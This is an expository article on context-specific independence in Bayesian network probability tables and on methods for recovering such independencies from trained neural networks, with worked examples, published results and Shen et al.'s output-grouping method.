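# Extracting Interpretable Local Conditional Dependencies from Trained Neural Networks

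## Conditional probability tables and independence that holds only in some contexts

Context-specific independence means that one random variable is independent of another in some situations but not in others. *Exploiting Contextual Independence in Probabilistic Inference*, by Poole and Zhang, uses the example of central air conditioning. The temperature inside a house depends on the thermostat but not the weather while the air conditioning is on, and on the weather but not the thermostat while it is off. In the 1990s, computer scientists developed explicit ways to write down such facts, mostly for Bayesian networks, which describe a probability distribution with a graph and a set of tables. A neural network trained on temperature records could reproduce the same behaviour, but no individual weight corresponds to "thermostat irrelevant when the system is off". Research on extracting local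 dependencies tries to recover such statements from the trained network, and the earlier explicit representations define what an extraction method has to produce.

### Factorisation, parents and the size of a table

Take variables X₁ to Xₙ in some chosen order. The chain rule of probability turns their joint distribution into a product with one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) · P(X₂ | X₁) · … · P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

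This factorisation is exact for every order of the variables, but it usually conditions each variable on more predecessors than it needs. Poole and Zhang define the parents of a variable as a minimal set of predecessors that makes it independent of the remaining ones. Each factor then simplifies to P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ). The graph of the Bayesian network has an arrow from every parent to its child and contains no cycles.

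Each variable has a conditional probability table (CPT), with one column for every combination of its parents' values. Each column holds a probability distribution over the values of the variable. The number of columns is the product of the number of values each parent can take. With n binary parents there are 2ⁿ columns, which is 8 for three parents, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty.

Those columns must be filled in by an expert or estimated from data. An expert can fill in only a few by hand, and an estimate from data uses, for each column, only the cases that match that column's combination. Chickering, Heckerman and Meek, in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure* (1997), worked with one data set in which 57 positions of a DNA sequence, each with four possible letters, are the parents of a single yes-or-no variable. A full table would have 4⁵⁷ columns,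 about 2 × 10³⁴, and the data set has 106 cases. *Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing* (2025) still gives the exponential growth of tables with the number of parents as the reason learning methods must choose a network's edges carefully. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) discusses methods that approximate a table from far fewer expert judgements than a full one requires.

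### Independence in a context

The graph of a Bayesian network can express ordinary conditional independence: X is independent of Y given Z if P(X | Z, Y) = P(X | Z) for every value of Z. It has no way to express an independence that holds for one value of Z and fails for another. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (1996), supplied the definition that later work uses. Let X, Y, Z and C be sets of variables with no member in common, and let c be one particular assignment of values to C. Then X and Y are contextually independent given Z and the context c if

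P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c) whenever P(Y, Z, c) > 0.

The equality has to hold only for the assignment c. The condition at the end excludes combinations of values that never occur. Z may be empty, as it is in the simplest cases.

Their running example has a variable X with three binary parents, U, V and W. When U is true, the probability of X is the same whatever V and W are; when U is false, V and W matter. Here is a table with that pattern (the numbers are only for illustration):

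| U | true | true | true | true | false | false | false | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | true | true | false | false | true | true | false | false |
| W | true | false | true | false | true | false | true | false |
| P(X = true) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The first four columns are equal, so X is independent of V and W in the context U = true. The other four are not all equal, so the independence fails in the context U = false. One distribution can replace the first four columns, so at most five distributions need to be specified instead of eight.

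The savings in table size grow with the number of parents. Boutilier and colleagues consider a child with five binary parents, A, B₁, B₂, B₃ and B₄, where B₁ and B₂ matter only if A is true and B₃ and B₄ matter only if A is false. The full table has 32 columns. The same information fits in two four-column tables and a fixed rule that chooses between them by the value of A.

A context-specific independence in one table "may have global implications" for the network, as *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) puts it. Boutilier and colleagues call an edge from a parent to its child vacuous in a context if the child is independent of that parent there. To find the independencies that hold in a context, they delete its vacuous edges and apply d-separation, the standard graphical test for conditional independence, to the remaining graph. They prove that every independence found this way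 holds. They also prove that no method could find more from the graph and the local independencies alone, because some distribution consistent with both has no other independencies.

### One table, stored three ways

A default table lists some columns individually and uses one default column for the rest. If the default covers the four columns with U true, the example needs five columns.

A tree CPT is a decision tree whose leaves hold the columns. In the example, a lookup starts at the root with U, then checks V and W if needed. If U is true, the probability is 0.9. If U is false and V is true, it is 0.4 regardless of W. If U and V are both false, it is 0.7 or 0.4, depending on W. The path to each of the four leaves is a context in the narrow sense, meaning fixed values for some of the parents.

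Two of those leaves hold the same distribution, 0.4. A decision-graph CPT merges them, leaving three columns. The merged leaf's context is "U is false, and either V is true or W is false", which no single set of fixed values can express. Chickering and colleagues point out that any two equal columns amount to an independence of this broader kind, because once we know that the parents are in one of those two combinations, the child does not depend on which one it is. If a context can be any set of parent combinations, then finding context-specific independence is the same task as finding repeated columns.

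The narrow and broad senses differ in practice because a tree may not show an independence that is in the table. When U and W are both false, the sixth and eighth columns apply. Both contain 0.4, so V is irrelevant in that context. But the tree above branches on V before it reaches W. Boutilier and colleagues count a parent as irrelevant in a context if it appears on no path compatible with that context. Their test never finds a false independence, but it misses this one. Swapping V and W in the tree does not help much. The new tree also has four leaves, and it shows that V is irrelevant when U and W are false, but it no longer shows that W is irrelevant when U is false and V is true. Some sets of contexts do not fit any tree. Poole and Zhang give five contexts over three binary variables that cover every combination exactly once, but no variable appears in all five, so none can be the root.

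Trees are still a reasonable representation. In Poole and Zhang's main example, a tree reduces a table with four binary parents and 16 columns to six contexts. They also explain that trees scale better than tables because adding a binary parent doubles the size of a table but may add only one leaf to a tree if that parent matters in a single context.

### Learning the contexts from data

In these examples the table was given, so finding the contexts meant inspecting it. With only data, one has to search for the contexts and probabilities together. *Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure* (Friedman and Goldszmidt, 1996) does this by looking for a network with a low description length, which is the number of bits needed to store the network plus the number needed to store the data using the network. Each probability in a table takes ½ log₂ N bits to store, where N is the number of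 training cases.

Their example is a burglar alarm. Whether it sounds depends on whether it is armed, whether there is a burglary and whether there is an earthquake. A full table has eight parameters. A default table has five, because it uses the fact that an unarmed alarm never sounds. A tree needs only four, because it can also use the fact that an earthquake makes no difference to an armed alarm during a burglary. At N = 1,000, the full table takes about 40 bits and the tree about 30, including the bits that describe its shape. The difference matters on small data sets, where a learner that uses full tables may drop the earthquake, a real parent, from the graph because the extra parameters take more bits than the better fit saves.

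The search is greedy. It starts with a single leaf, splits it on whichever parent gives the best score, and repeats this at each new leaf until the training cases there run out or no longer differ in the child's value, or no parents remain to split on. A second pass works from the bottom up and replaces a subtree with a leaf whenever the leaf scores at least as well. For default tables, the search adds one column at a time for as long as the score improves. Friedman and Goldszmidt drew between 500 and 16,000 cases from three expert-built networks and repeated each run on ten samples. Trees and default tables both approached the true distribution faster than full tables did. With 1,000 cases from a network for diagnosing carpal tunnel syndrome, the distance from the true distribution (cross-entropy, lower is better) was 0.954 with full tables, 0.855 with trees and 0.778 with default tables.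 The learned graphs had larger parent sets but fewer parameters. Default tables are cruder than trees, so it is a little surprising that they did better at small and medium sample sizes. Friedman and Goldszmidt's explanation, that default tables need less bookkeeping and happen to suit the greedy search, is a guess.

Chickering and colleagues extended the search to decision graphs. Their algorithm can split a leaf on all the values of a parent, split it on one value against the rest, or merge two leaves. At each step it takes the operation that most raises the Bayesian score, the posterior probability of the structure given the data. Merging helped in every comparison. In one experiment they drew 1,000 cases from ALARM, a hand-built network for monitoring patients, and searched for the graph and the local structure together. On a logarithmic scale where the worst result is 0, a search with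 full tables reached 255, the best search with trees reached 256, and the best search with decision graphs reached 1,136, so nearly all of the improvement over full tables came with merging.

Those figures report the same score that the search maximises, and Chickering and colleagues say they did not measure predictive accuracy. The figures show that the richer search space contains better-scoring structures and that a greedy search can find them, but not how well the resulting networks predict new cases. The searches still return a list of contexts that a person can read off the leaves, though some of those contexts may be wrong.

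### Tables that a function computes

The other way round the exponential table is never to write it. In a functional CPT a formula with a modest number of parameters takes the parents' values and computes the child's distribution. Shen, Choi and Darwiche (2020), in *A New Perspective on Learning Context-Specific Independence*, give the logistic function as an example:

P(X = 1 | u₁, …, uₙ) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ), with σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

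A logistic CPT with n binary parents has n + 1 parameters where the table has 2ⁿ, so 11 instead of 1,024 for ten parents. However, reasoning with such a function, for instance to find the most probable parent values given an observed child, is hard in general. Switching parent uᵢ from 0 to 1 also adds θᵢ to the log-odds of X no matter what values the other parents take, so every parent matters either in all contexts or in none. A logistic CPT therefore cannot represent the table for U, V and W above with any choice of weights.

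A hidden layer removes that restriction, because a hidden unit can respond to combinations of parents. Bengio and Bengio, in *Modeling High-Dimensional Discrete Data with Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (1999), built a single network that computes every factor of a factorisation at once. It starts from the full left-to-right form, in which each variable Zᵢ has all of its predecessors Z₁, …, Zᵢ₋₁ as parents. Each variable has one input group, one hidden group and one output group of units, apart from a few groups at the ends that the model does not need. Hidden group j receives connections only from input groups before j, and output group i only from hidden groups up to and including i, so the output for Zᵢ depends only on its predecessors. The third output group, for example, is connected to the second and third hidden groups, which receive input only from Z₁ and Z₂. Each output group gives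 a distribution over its variable, and the log-probability of a whole case is the sum of the log-probabilities that the output groups assign to the observed values.

Training adjusts the weights by gradient methods to raise the total log-probability of the training cases, with a penalty on large weights. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the size of a hidden group times the square of the number of variables. All the conditional distributions share hidden units, so what the network learns for one variable can help it predict another. Because the network only approximates the distributions, the order of the variables can change its predictions, though it does not affect exact tables.

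Bengio and Bengio also removed connections. For each pair of variables, they computed a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic from the training data, which measures how far the pair's joint distribution is from the product of the two separate distributions. They kept the pairs above a threshold chosen by cross-validation and deleted the direct connections for the rest. They tested the model on four data sets: DNA sequences (180 binary variables), mushrooms (22 variables), audiology records (69) and soybean diseases (35). The comparison included naive Bayes, which treats all variables as independent, a Bayesian network with ordinary tables over the selected pairs, and the logistic version of the model without hidden units. The figures are average negative log-likelihoods on held-out cases, so lower is better.

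| Model | DNA | Mushroom | Audiology | Soybean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100.4 | 47.00 | 36.40 | 34.74 |
| Ordinary tables | 108.1 | 44.68 | 16.56 | 43.65 |
| Logistic, all connections | 83.2 | 42.51 | 17.69 | 16.95 |
| Logistic, pruned | 91.2 | 43.87 | 16.69 | 19.06 |
| Neural network, all connections | 120.0 | 33.58 | 17.39 | 21.65 |
| Neural network, pruned | 82.9 | 31.25 | 16.37 | 16.55 |

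The pruned network has the best figure in every column, and the differences are statistically significant except against the pruned logistic model on the audiology data. On the DNA data, pruning improved the network's figure from 120.0, which was worse than naive Bayes, to 82.9. Pruning appears to have reduced overfitting, since the fully connected network had far more weights than 2,000 training cases could determine.

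The logistic results are evidence against reading the deleted connections as independencies that the method discovered. The same kind of pruning made the logistic model worse on three of the four data sets, and on the DNA data the loss rose from 83.2 to 91.2. If the deleted pairs had been irrelevant, deleting them should have barely changed the loss. A pairwise test can also miss a dependence. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent fair coin flips and Z₃ is 1 exactly when they differ, every pair looks independent although the first two variables together determine the third. Bengio and Bengio call the procedure "highly heuristic". Deleting the connection for a pair also may not remove the influence of one variable on the other. If the test discards the pair Z₁ and Z₃ but keeps Z₁ with Z₂ and Z₂ with Z₃, then Z₁ still feeds the second hidden group, which feeds the third output, so Z₁ can still influence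 the prediction of Z₃.

Two other features of the pruning matter more for recovering contexts. First, the pruning is global. A pair of variables either keeps its direct connections for all values of the other variables or loses them for all values, so the pruning cannot show that V matters only when U is false. Second, the statistics come from counts over the training data. Bengio and Bengio could have computed them all without training a network, so the list of surviving pairs contains nothing that the network learned.

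The only direct way to find out what the network has learned is to run it on a combination of parent values, which gives a distribution. For three binary parents, eight runs rebuild the whole CPT, and comparing its columns gives the contexts, as in the example with U, V and W. The last variable in the DNA data has 179 binary predecessors, which makes 2¹⁷⁹ combinations, too many to run. The network may still give many of those combinations the same distribution, but it has no explicit list of contexts like the leaves of a tree learned by search. Can we recover the contexts from the trained network?

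## What counts as an independence inside a trained network

To say that a trained network contains the context "V and W are irrelevant when U is true", we need a condition that the network either meets or fails. Let f(u) be the distribution over X that the network returns for a combination u of parent values. Divide the parents into a set C, whose values the context c fixes, a set Y of inputs that may be irrelevant, and a set Z with all the others. The network has a context-specific independence (CSI) between X and Y in the context c if

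f(c, z, y) = f(c, z, y′) for every z and every pair y, y′.

An independence holds in a context if, for every value of Z, changing Y leaves the network's output distribution unchanged. For U, V and W, the context is U = true, Y contains V and W, and Z is empty, so four runs of the network are enough to check it. Boutilier and colleagues gave the same definition for probability distributions, except that theirs uses the true probability instead of the network's output and compares only combinations with positive probability. The definition for networks drops that restriction, since a network returns an output for every combination, including those that never occur.

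### True distributions, data, outputs and internals

The statement "V is irrelevant when U is true" can refer to the true distribution, a data set, a network's outputs or the computation inside the network, and it can hold for one of these but not another.

For the true distribution, an independence means that certain columns of the true CPT are equal. Outside simulations, nobody can inspect those columns, and estimates of equal columns from a finite sample rarely match. If X is true with probability 0.9 in two columns and each column has 20 cases, the two counts of X = true agree only about one time in five. A statistical test therefore checks whether the counts differ by more than chance would produce. *Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* (2026) argues that a yes-or-no answer may not explain why a variable matters, because dependence often occurs in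 subpopulations, the tails of a distribution or particular contexts. Its proposed test also estimates how observing a possibly irrelevant variable changes the distribution of X, and how that change differs between contexts.

The independences in a trained network can differ from those in both the training data and the true distribution. With few training cases or a strong penalty on large weights, the network may ignore an input that has a small real effect, which creates an independence that the true distribution doesn't have. It may also fit noise and so lack a real independence.

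The internal computation can depend on an input that has no effect on the output. Shen and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs 1 if 1.15U₁ + 0.95U₂ − 1.05U₃ is at least 0.52, and 0 otherwise. When U₁ and U₂ are both 1, the sum is 2.10 if U₃ is 0 and 1.05 if U₃ is 1, so the output is 1 either way. A smooth network can do something similar by cancellation, if two hidden units both copy V and the output adds one and subtracts the other. A search of the activations will find V, although V does not affect the prediction. If changing V changes nothing inside the network, however, it cannot change the output.

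The definition above refers only to outputs, so anyone who can run the network can check it, and two networks with identical outputs have the same CSIs even if their weights differ. Similarly, *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) analyses the function from features to decisions that a yes-or-no classifier computes, regardless of how the classifier is implemented.

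### How close is close enough

Suppose the true table has 0.90 in all four columns with U true, and a trained network outputs 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.92. The network has no CSI there under the exact definition. Smooth networks will nearly always fail that definition, because training stops at an approximation and nothing in training forces the four outputs to be identical. A usable definition therefore has to allow small differences between the outputs, up to a set tolerance.

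A worst-case tolerance limits the largest difference between any two outputs in the context, which is 0.03 here. An average tolerance limits the average deviation from the mean output, weighted by how often each combination occurs. If the four combinations are equally common, the mean is 0.905 and the average deviation is 0.01. With a limit of 0.02, the independence fails the worst-case tolerance but passes the average one.

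The gap between the largest difference and the average deviation can be much larger. Suppose three combinations of V and W give 0.90 and the fourth, which occurs once in a thousand cases, gives 0.50. The largest difference is 0.40, but the average deviation is below 0.001. Under an average rule, V and W would count as irrelevant, and the description would be badly wrong for the rare combination. With the same limit, a largest-difference rule never treats variables as irrelevant when the average rule does not, because the average deviation never exceeds the largest difference.

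Mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another, is also an average. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2016), in *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests*, restate the CSI of Boutilier and colleagues as zero mutual information in the context. An average of zero hides no dependence, because the information is zero only if every combination that occurs gives the same distribution. A positive average can hide large differences between combinations. One of their examples has two binary inputs, a binary context variable and an outcome with four values. If the second input equals the context variable, the outcome copies the first input. Otherwise the outcome is 2 or 3, decided by a coin flip. The first input therefore carries 1 bit about the outcome when the second input equals the context variable, and none when they differ. Averaged over the second input,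 it carries 0.5 bits whatever the value of the context variable, so the context appears to make no difference.

Poole (2013), in *Context-specific approximation in probabilistic inference*, uses a worst-case tolerance for Bayesian networks. He merges columns whose probabilities differ by at most a threshold and keeps each group's minimum and maximum, which guarantees bounds on every simplified answer. In an 18-variable network for diagnosing a car, the table for whether the car starts has 144 entries, which reduce to 58 rules with no approximation and 20 with a threshold of 0.1. The exact probability that the car starts is 0.280, and the 0.1 threshold gives bounds of 0.210 and 0.327, a wide interval for a modest tolerance. Poole could compute this interval only after simplifying, and he leaves open how to predict the error beforehand.

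A tolerance can also change which variable appears irrelevant. In one of Poole's examples, when B is true, the probability is 0.6 if C is true. If C is false, it is 0.8 when D is true and 0.4 when D is false. In the exact table, D is irrelevant when C is true, and C is never irrelevant. With a tolerance of 0.2, we can group by D instead, because the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8 when D is true and between 0.4 and 0.6 when D is false. C is then irrelevant for both values of D. This approximate description has two contexts instead of three, and it splits the exact context in which C is true.

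Whether two probabilities can be treated as equal also depends on more than the size of their difference. Poole repeats the observation that 0.6 and 0.7 may be similar enough to treat as the same, while 0.0001 and 0 differ in kind because a probability of 0 rules the event out. A limit on absolute differences treats the second pair as closer. His experiment did not correct for this, so it could merge 0 with 0.09.

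### Inputs that always move together

Suppose V and W have the same value in every training case, and X is true with probability 0.9 when both are true and 0.4 when both are false. Let the network be a single logistic unit, σ(−0.41 + aV + bW), with true coded as 1 and false as 0. The data determine that a + b is about 2.60, but not the individual values of a and b.

| a | b | Output when V is true and W is false | Input the network ignores |
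|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 0 | 0.90 | W |
| 0 | 2.60 | 0.40 | V |
| 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.71 | neither |

All three networks fit the data equally well. The initial weights and the penalty determine which one training produces, and a penalty on squared weights favours the third. A test that separates V from W therefore measures a by-product of training. It uses a combination of inputs outside the support, the set of input combinations that occur with positive probability, so training never corrected the network's output there.

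Restoring the positive-probability condition causes a different problem. Each value of V occurs with only one value of W, so there is nothing to compare and W counts as irrelevant given V. By the same argument, V counts as irrelevant given W. Both statements are true, but we cannot drop both variables. Poole and Zhang meet the same ambiguity when they define parents. They note that a variable has more than one minimal set of parents only when some predecessors are deterministic functions of others, and they allow any of the minimal sets.

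Nobody knows the exact support of a real distribution, and a training set contains only part of it. The 106 DNA cases described earlier cover almost none of the 4⁵⁷ possible combinations, though many of the missing ones could well occur. An extraction method that tests every combination mixes what the network learned with arbitrary behaviour, while one that tests only training cases will miss real exceptions. Sampling test inputs from a model of the data is a compromise between the two, but the result then depends on that model. A claimed independence is hard to interpret without the set of inputs used to check it.

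### Equal columns without an irrelevant input

Let X have three binary parents, and let P(X = 1) be 0.9 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0.1 if an even number are. The table has eight columns but only two different distributions, each appearing in four columns. Flipping any one parent while the other two stay fixed changes the parity, so P(X = 1) switches between 0.9 and 0.1. No choice of fixed values therefore makes a remaining parent irrelevant, and the table has no CSI in the narrow sense, where a context is a set of fixed values. The same holds for parity over any number of parents.

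In the broad sense, where a context can be any set of combinations of parent values, the table has two contexts, "odd" and "even", and X does not depend on the individual parents within either. However, we still need to look at every parent to find the parity. Under a narrow context such as U = true, we can skip V and W. Shen and colleagues note that a decision tree for parity over n variables needs all 2ⁿ leaves.

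Many functions fall between these extremes. Shen and colleagues generated data in which X depends only on how many of its parents are 1. With four parents, for example, P(X = 1) might be 0.05 if at most two are 1 and 0.95 otherwise. The table again has only two different distributions, but here narrow contexts exist. If any two parents are 0, the other two are irrelevant, and if any three parents are 1, the fourth is irrelevant. Describing the rule this way takes ten minimal contexts (six pairs and four triples), even though the rule can be stated in one short sentence.

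These ten contexts overlap, since four parents at 0 satisfy all six pairs. Poole and Zhang show the same overlap with two parents, B and C, where the probability takes one value when both are true and another otherwise. The minimal contexts are "B and C true", "B false" and "C false", and the last two overlap. A tree must assign each combination of values to exactly one leaf, so it has to lengthen one of these two, for instance "C false" to "B true and C false". For the same reason, the tree for U, V and W does not show that V is irrelevant when U and W are false.

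### What a check costs

A context that fixes c of n binary inputs leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ combinations of the others, and we may have to run the network on all of these combinations to confirm that the remaining inputs are irrelevant. This is easy with 20 inputs and 5 fixed, which takes 32,768 runs, but infeasible for the last DNA variable, which has 179 predecessors and would take 2¹⁵⁹ runs with 20 of them fixed.

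Refuting a claimed independence takes less computation than proving it, because two runs with different outputs are enough. Sampling can also support claims that only need to hold on average. If 10,000 randomly drawn combinations all give the same output, we can be 95% confident that the sampler has less than a 0.03% chance of drawing an exception. Such a sample cannot establish a worst-case claim, because an untested combination may give a very different output. A zero gradient is even weaker evidence, because it describes only tiny changes around one input.

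Knowing the formula behind the outputs can make exhaustive runs unnecessary. Shih and colleagues study naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent once the class is known. They build a decision diagram one feature at a time and merge two branches whenever the remaining features would lead to the same decisions from both. For n binary features, the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to 2^(n/2), rather than 2ⁿ. They prove that building the diagram is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely even for this simple model. Neural networks can represent far more complicated functions, so methods that recover contexts from them have to restrict the network, restrict the contexts or accept a statistical guarantee.

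### Independence in blocks and regions

Some related definitions weaken the requirement that Y can take any value. *Contextual Weak Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Wong and Butz, 2013) considers a table in which Z and W can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3. In the context Y = 0 (Y is a single variable here), the values 0 and 1 of X occur only when Z and W are both 0 or 1, and X = 2 occurs only when both are 2 or 3. X depends on Z and W, so CSI fails. But within the block where Z and W are 0 or 1, the distribution of X is the same for all four combinations. The paper calls this contextual weak independence, which requires that the values separate cleanly into such blocks and that the independence holds in at least one of them.

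The blocks exist because some probabilities are exactly zero. A network with the usual softmax output gives every value of X a positive probability for every input, so all the blocks merge into one and contextual weak independence becomes ordinary CSI. Finding such blocks in a network would first require deciding which small probabilities to count as zero.

Continuous inputs also need regions, because few cases, if any, share one exact value of a continuous variable. *On Discovery of Local Independence over Continuous Variables via Neural Contextual Decomposition* (2023) gives this as a limit on applying CSI. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) defines independence within an arbitrary region of inputs. In its example, an agent, a block and an obstacle stand on a line from 0 to 100. The agent moves two units to the right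 and pushes any block in its way until an obstacle stops it. With the agent at 49, the block at 50 and the obstacle at 20, the block ends up at 52. It would end up there for almost any other position of the obstacle, which matters only when it is just ahead of the block. The region where the obstacle is irrelevant depends on how the positions relate to one another, so no list of fixed values describes it.

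Chuck and colleagues call a region an invariant preimage with respect to some variables if any two states in the region that agree on those variables have the same outcome. This condition alone is too easy to satisfy. In any network, the region "V equals W" makes W irrelevant given V, as in the example of inputs that always move together, and a region with a single state makes every variable irrelevant. They therefore multiply each region's size by the number of variables the outcome depends on there, and look for the division into regions with the smallest total. This favours large regions with few relevant variables. They also describe a looser version in which a variable counts as a cause only if changing it alters the outcome in at least a given percentage of states. This version tolerates rare exceptions, as an average does.

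### A fixed decision without a fixed probability

Many explanation methods identify which inputs determine a classifier's decision, and their results look like contexts. Shih and colleagues use a classifier that decides whether to admit a student from four yes-or-no features: work experience (W), first-time applicant (F), entrance exam passed (E) and good grades (G). It admits a student if the probability of admission is at least 0.5. The table gives that probability for all 16 combinations, with + for yes and − for no.

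| | W+, G+ | W+, G− | W−, G+ | W−, G− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F+, E+ | 0.9971 | 0.5642 | 0.6105 | 0.0060 |
| F+, E− | 0.9890 | 0.2552 | 0.2933 | 0.0016 |
| F−, E+ | 0.9732 | 0.1218 | 0.1438 | 0.0006 |
| F−, E− | 0.9057 | 0.0354 | 0.0426 | 0.0002 |

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of the student's own feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. A student with all four features has three sufficient reasons. Work experience and good grades are enough, because every entry in the W+, G+ column is above 0.5. The other two are W, F and E, and F, E and G. Informal descriptions that call these sets "smallest" can mislead, since the sets differ in size and each is minimal only in that no part of it would be enough. Shih and colleagues introduced the idea as the prime-implicant explanation, and *Logic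 for Explainable AI* (2023) lists "abductive explanation" as another name for it. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) notes that one decision can have a very large number of sufficient reasons.

Each of these sets fixes the decision but not the probability. With W, F and E all positive, the classifier always admits, but the probability is 0.5642 with poor grades and 0.9971 with good ones. This classifier has no CSIs. Like a logistic CPT, a naive Bayes classifier adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each feature, and here none of the four amounts is zero. Treating sufficient reasons as CSIs would therefore produce three false ones. Methods that threshold a network's output before looking for contexts can produce false CSIs in the same way.

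A CSI implies a fixed decision only if all the remaining inputs are irrelevant. In Boutilier and colleagues' five-parent table, B₃ and B₄ are irrelevant when A is true, which is a CSI, but B₁ and B₂ still matter, so the decision need not be fixed.

Sufficient reasons also have the support problem. Suppose every student who passes the exam has good grades. Then two cells in each of the G− columns never occur, and passing the exam is enough for admission when combined with either work experience or being a first-time applicant. The two longer reasons each lose a condition. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) studies such cases in general and finds that ignoring the constraints can make reasons needlessly long and miss some altogether.

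*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for a rule on a few input values, called an anchor, that keeps the prediction the same with high probability, rather than with certainty, when the other values change. The rule must reach a required precision, which the documentation for the software library Alibi describes as the probability that the model gives the same label on inputs the rule covers. Among rules that reach it, the method prefers the one that covers the most inputs. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any black box. In the paper's user study, people given anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations or none. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) classes such methods as approximations to sufficient reasons.

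An anchor's precision depends on how the method samples the other inputs. Take the rule "work experience and first-time applicant", which fails only when the exam and the grades are both negative. If the four combinations of exam and grades are equally likely, its precision is 75%. If half the students pass the exam and, independently, 90% have good grades, its precision is 95%. The classifier is the same in both cases, and the probability of admission it predicts for applicants who meet the rule still ranges from 0.2552 to 0.9971.

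## Grouping contexts by the network's output

The columns that a trained network computes are almost never exactly equal, so Shen and colleagues group combinations with similar outputs and give each group a single distribution. The columns within a group are then equal by construction, and each group is a context in the broad sense.

They call the result a functional context-specific CPT. It has k contexts, each with its own CPT column, and every combination of parent values belongs to exactly one context. A tree CPT also fits this description, with its leaves as the contexts. The new part is that any function, including a neural network, may assign combinations to contexts. To look up a distribution, we run the network on the parents' values, find which of k intervals contains the output, and return the column for that interval.

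### Sorting the cases and cutting the list

The method starts from a data set in which each case has values for X and its parents, where X is either 0 or 1.

1. Train a network f to predict the probability that X = 1 from the parents. This is an ordinary functional CPT.
2. Run f on every training case and sort the cases by its output.
3. Try a threshold T in each gap of the sorted list. Each T splits the cases into those with f(u) ≤ T and the rest. On each side, estimate one CPT column by counting how often X is 1 there. Keep the T with the highest conditional log-likelihood, which is the sum over all cases of the log-probability that a case's column gives to its observed X.
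4. Do the same inside each group, and stop when the likelihood on held-out validation data falls or hardly improves.

With N cases there are at most N + 1 thresholds to try. Moving from one threshold to the next only shifts some cases across the cut, so one search takes a single pass over the sorted list.

Only the order of the outputs matters after step 2. Doubling the network's log-odds everywhere would change its probabilities a lot but leave the groups the same. The method uses the network to rank the combinations and estimates the probabilities from the data. It therefore needs a binary X, because outputs for three or more values have no single order.

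The paper's example has two parents, five cases and the network f(u₁, u₂) = σ(6u₁u₂ − 4u₁ − 3u₂ + 2). Sorted by output, the cases are:

| Case | U₁ | U₂ | X | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | σ(−2) = 0.12 |
| d₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | σ(−1) = 0.27 |
| d₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | σ(1) = 0.73 |
| d₅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | σ(1) = 0.73 |
| d₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | σ(2) = 0.88 |

Shen and colleagues illustrate the split with a threshold of 0 before the sigmoid, or 0.5 after it. Cases d₂ and d₄, where the parents U₁ and U₂ differ, fall below the threshold, and the other three, where U₁ and U₂ are equal, fall above it. Counting cases gives P(X = 1) = 1/2 in the low group and 2/3 in the high group.

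The selection rule in step 3 would not choose this cut, though. Here are the likelihoods of all the possible cuts:

| Low group | High group | P(X = 1), low | P(X = 1), high | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | all five | – | 0.60 | −3.37 |
| d₂ | d₄, d₃, d₅, d₁ | 0 | 0.75 | −2.25 |
| d₂, d₄ | d₃, d₅, d₁ | 0.50 | 0.67 | −3.30 |
| d₂, d₄, d₃, d₅ | d₁ | 0.50 | 1 | −2.77 |

The best cut isolates d₂, the combination U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0. All other combinations share the same column, so U₂ is irrelevant when U₁ = 0, and U₁ is irrelevant when U₂ = 1. These are CSIs in the narrow sense. The illustrated cut gives none, because it groups combinations by whether U₁ and U₂ differ, which is parity over two parents. The same network can therefore give narrow contexts or only broad ones, depending on the threshold.

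The winning group also pools outputs from 0.27 to 0.88. The method does not limit how far apart the network's outputs in a group can be, and it ignores any difference that does not improve the fit to the data. With five cases, whether a difference improves the fit is mostly noise, and a probability of exactly 0 estimated from one case is too confident. In the experiments, Shen and colleagues add one to every count to make such estimates less extreme. Cutting further would not help here, because after three cuts each of the four combinations has its own column, which is the full table again. This is why validation data are needed to decide when to stop.

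### Likelihood on synthetic data and digits

In the main experiments, the network had one hidden layer of 16 units. Shen and colleagues compared it with its own grouped version and with a tree CPT learned with ID3, a standard algorithm that splits on one variable at a time. They increased the number of groups and the depth of the tree, and recorded the conditional likelihood at each size. They fitted the tree to the data alone. Fitting it to the network's outputs would have given a closer comparison, because it would have separated the benefit of having a network from the benefit of grouping contexts by its output.

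The synthetic data follow the earlier counting rule, in which P(X = 1) is 0.05 if the fraction of parents equal to 1 is at most 1/k, and 0.95 otherwise. The study used k = 2, 4 and 8 and made the two cases equally common. The grouped CPT reached a good likelihood with only a few groups, and did better than both the tree and the network it came from.

The gain over the network makes sense because the true table has two distinct columns, and the network approximates the jump between them with a smooth function. Its outputs therefore differ slightly for each combination, and re-estimating one number per group averages out those errors.

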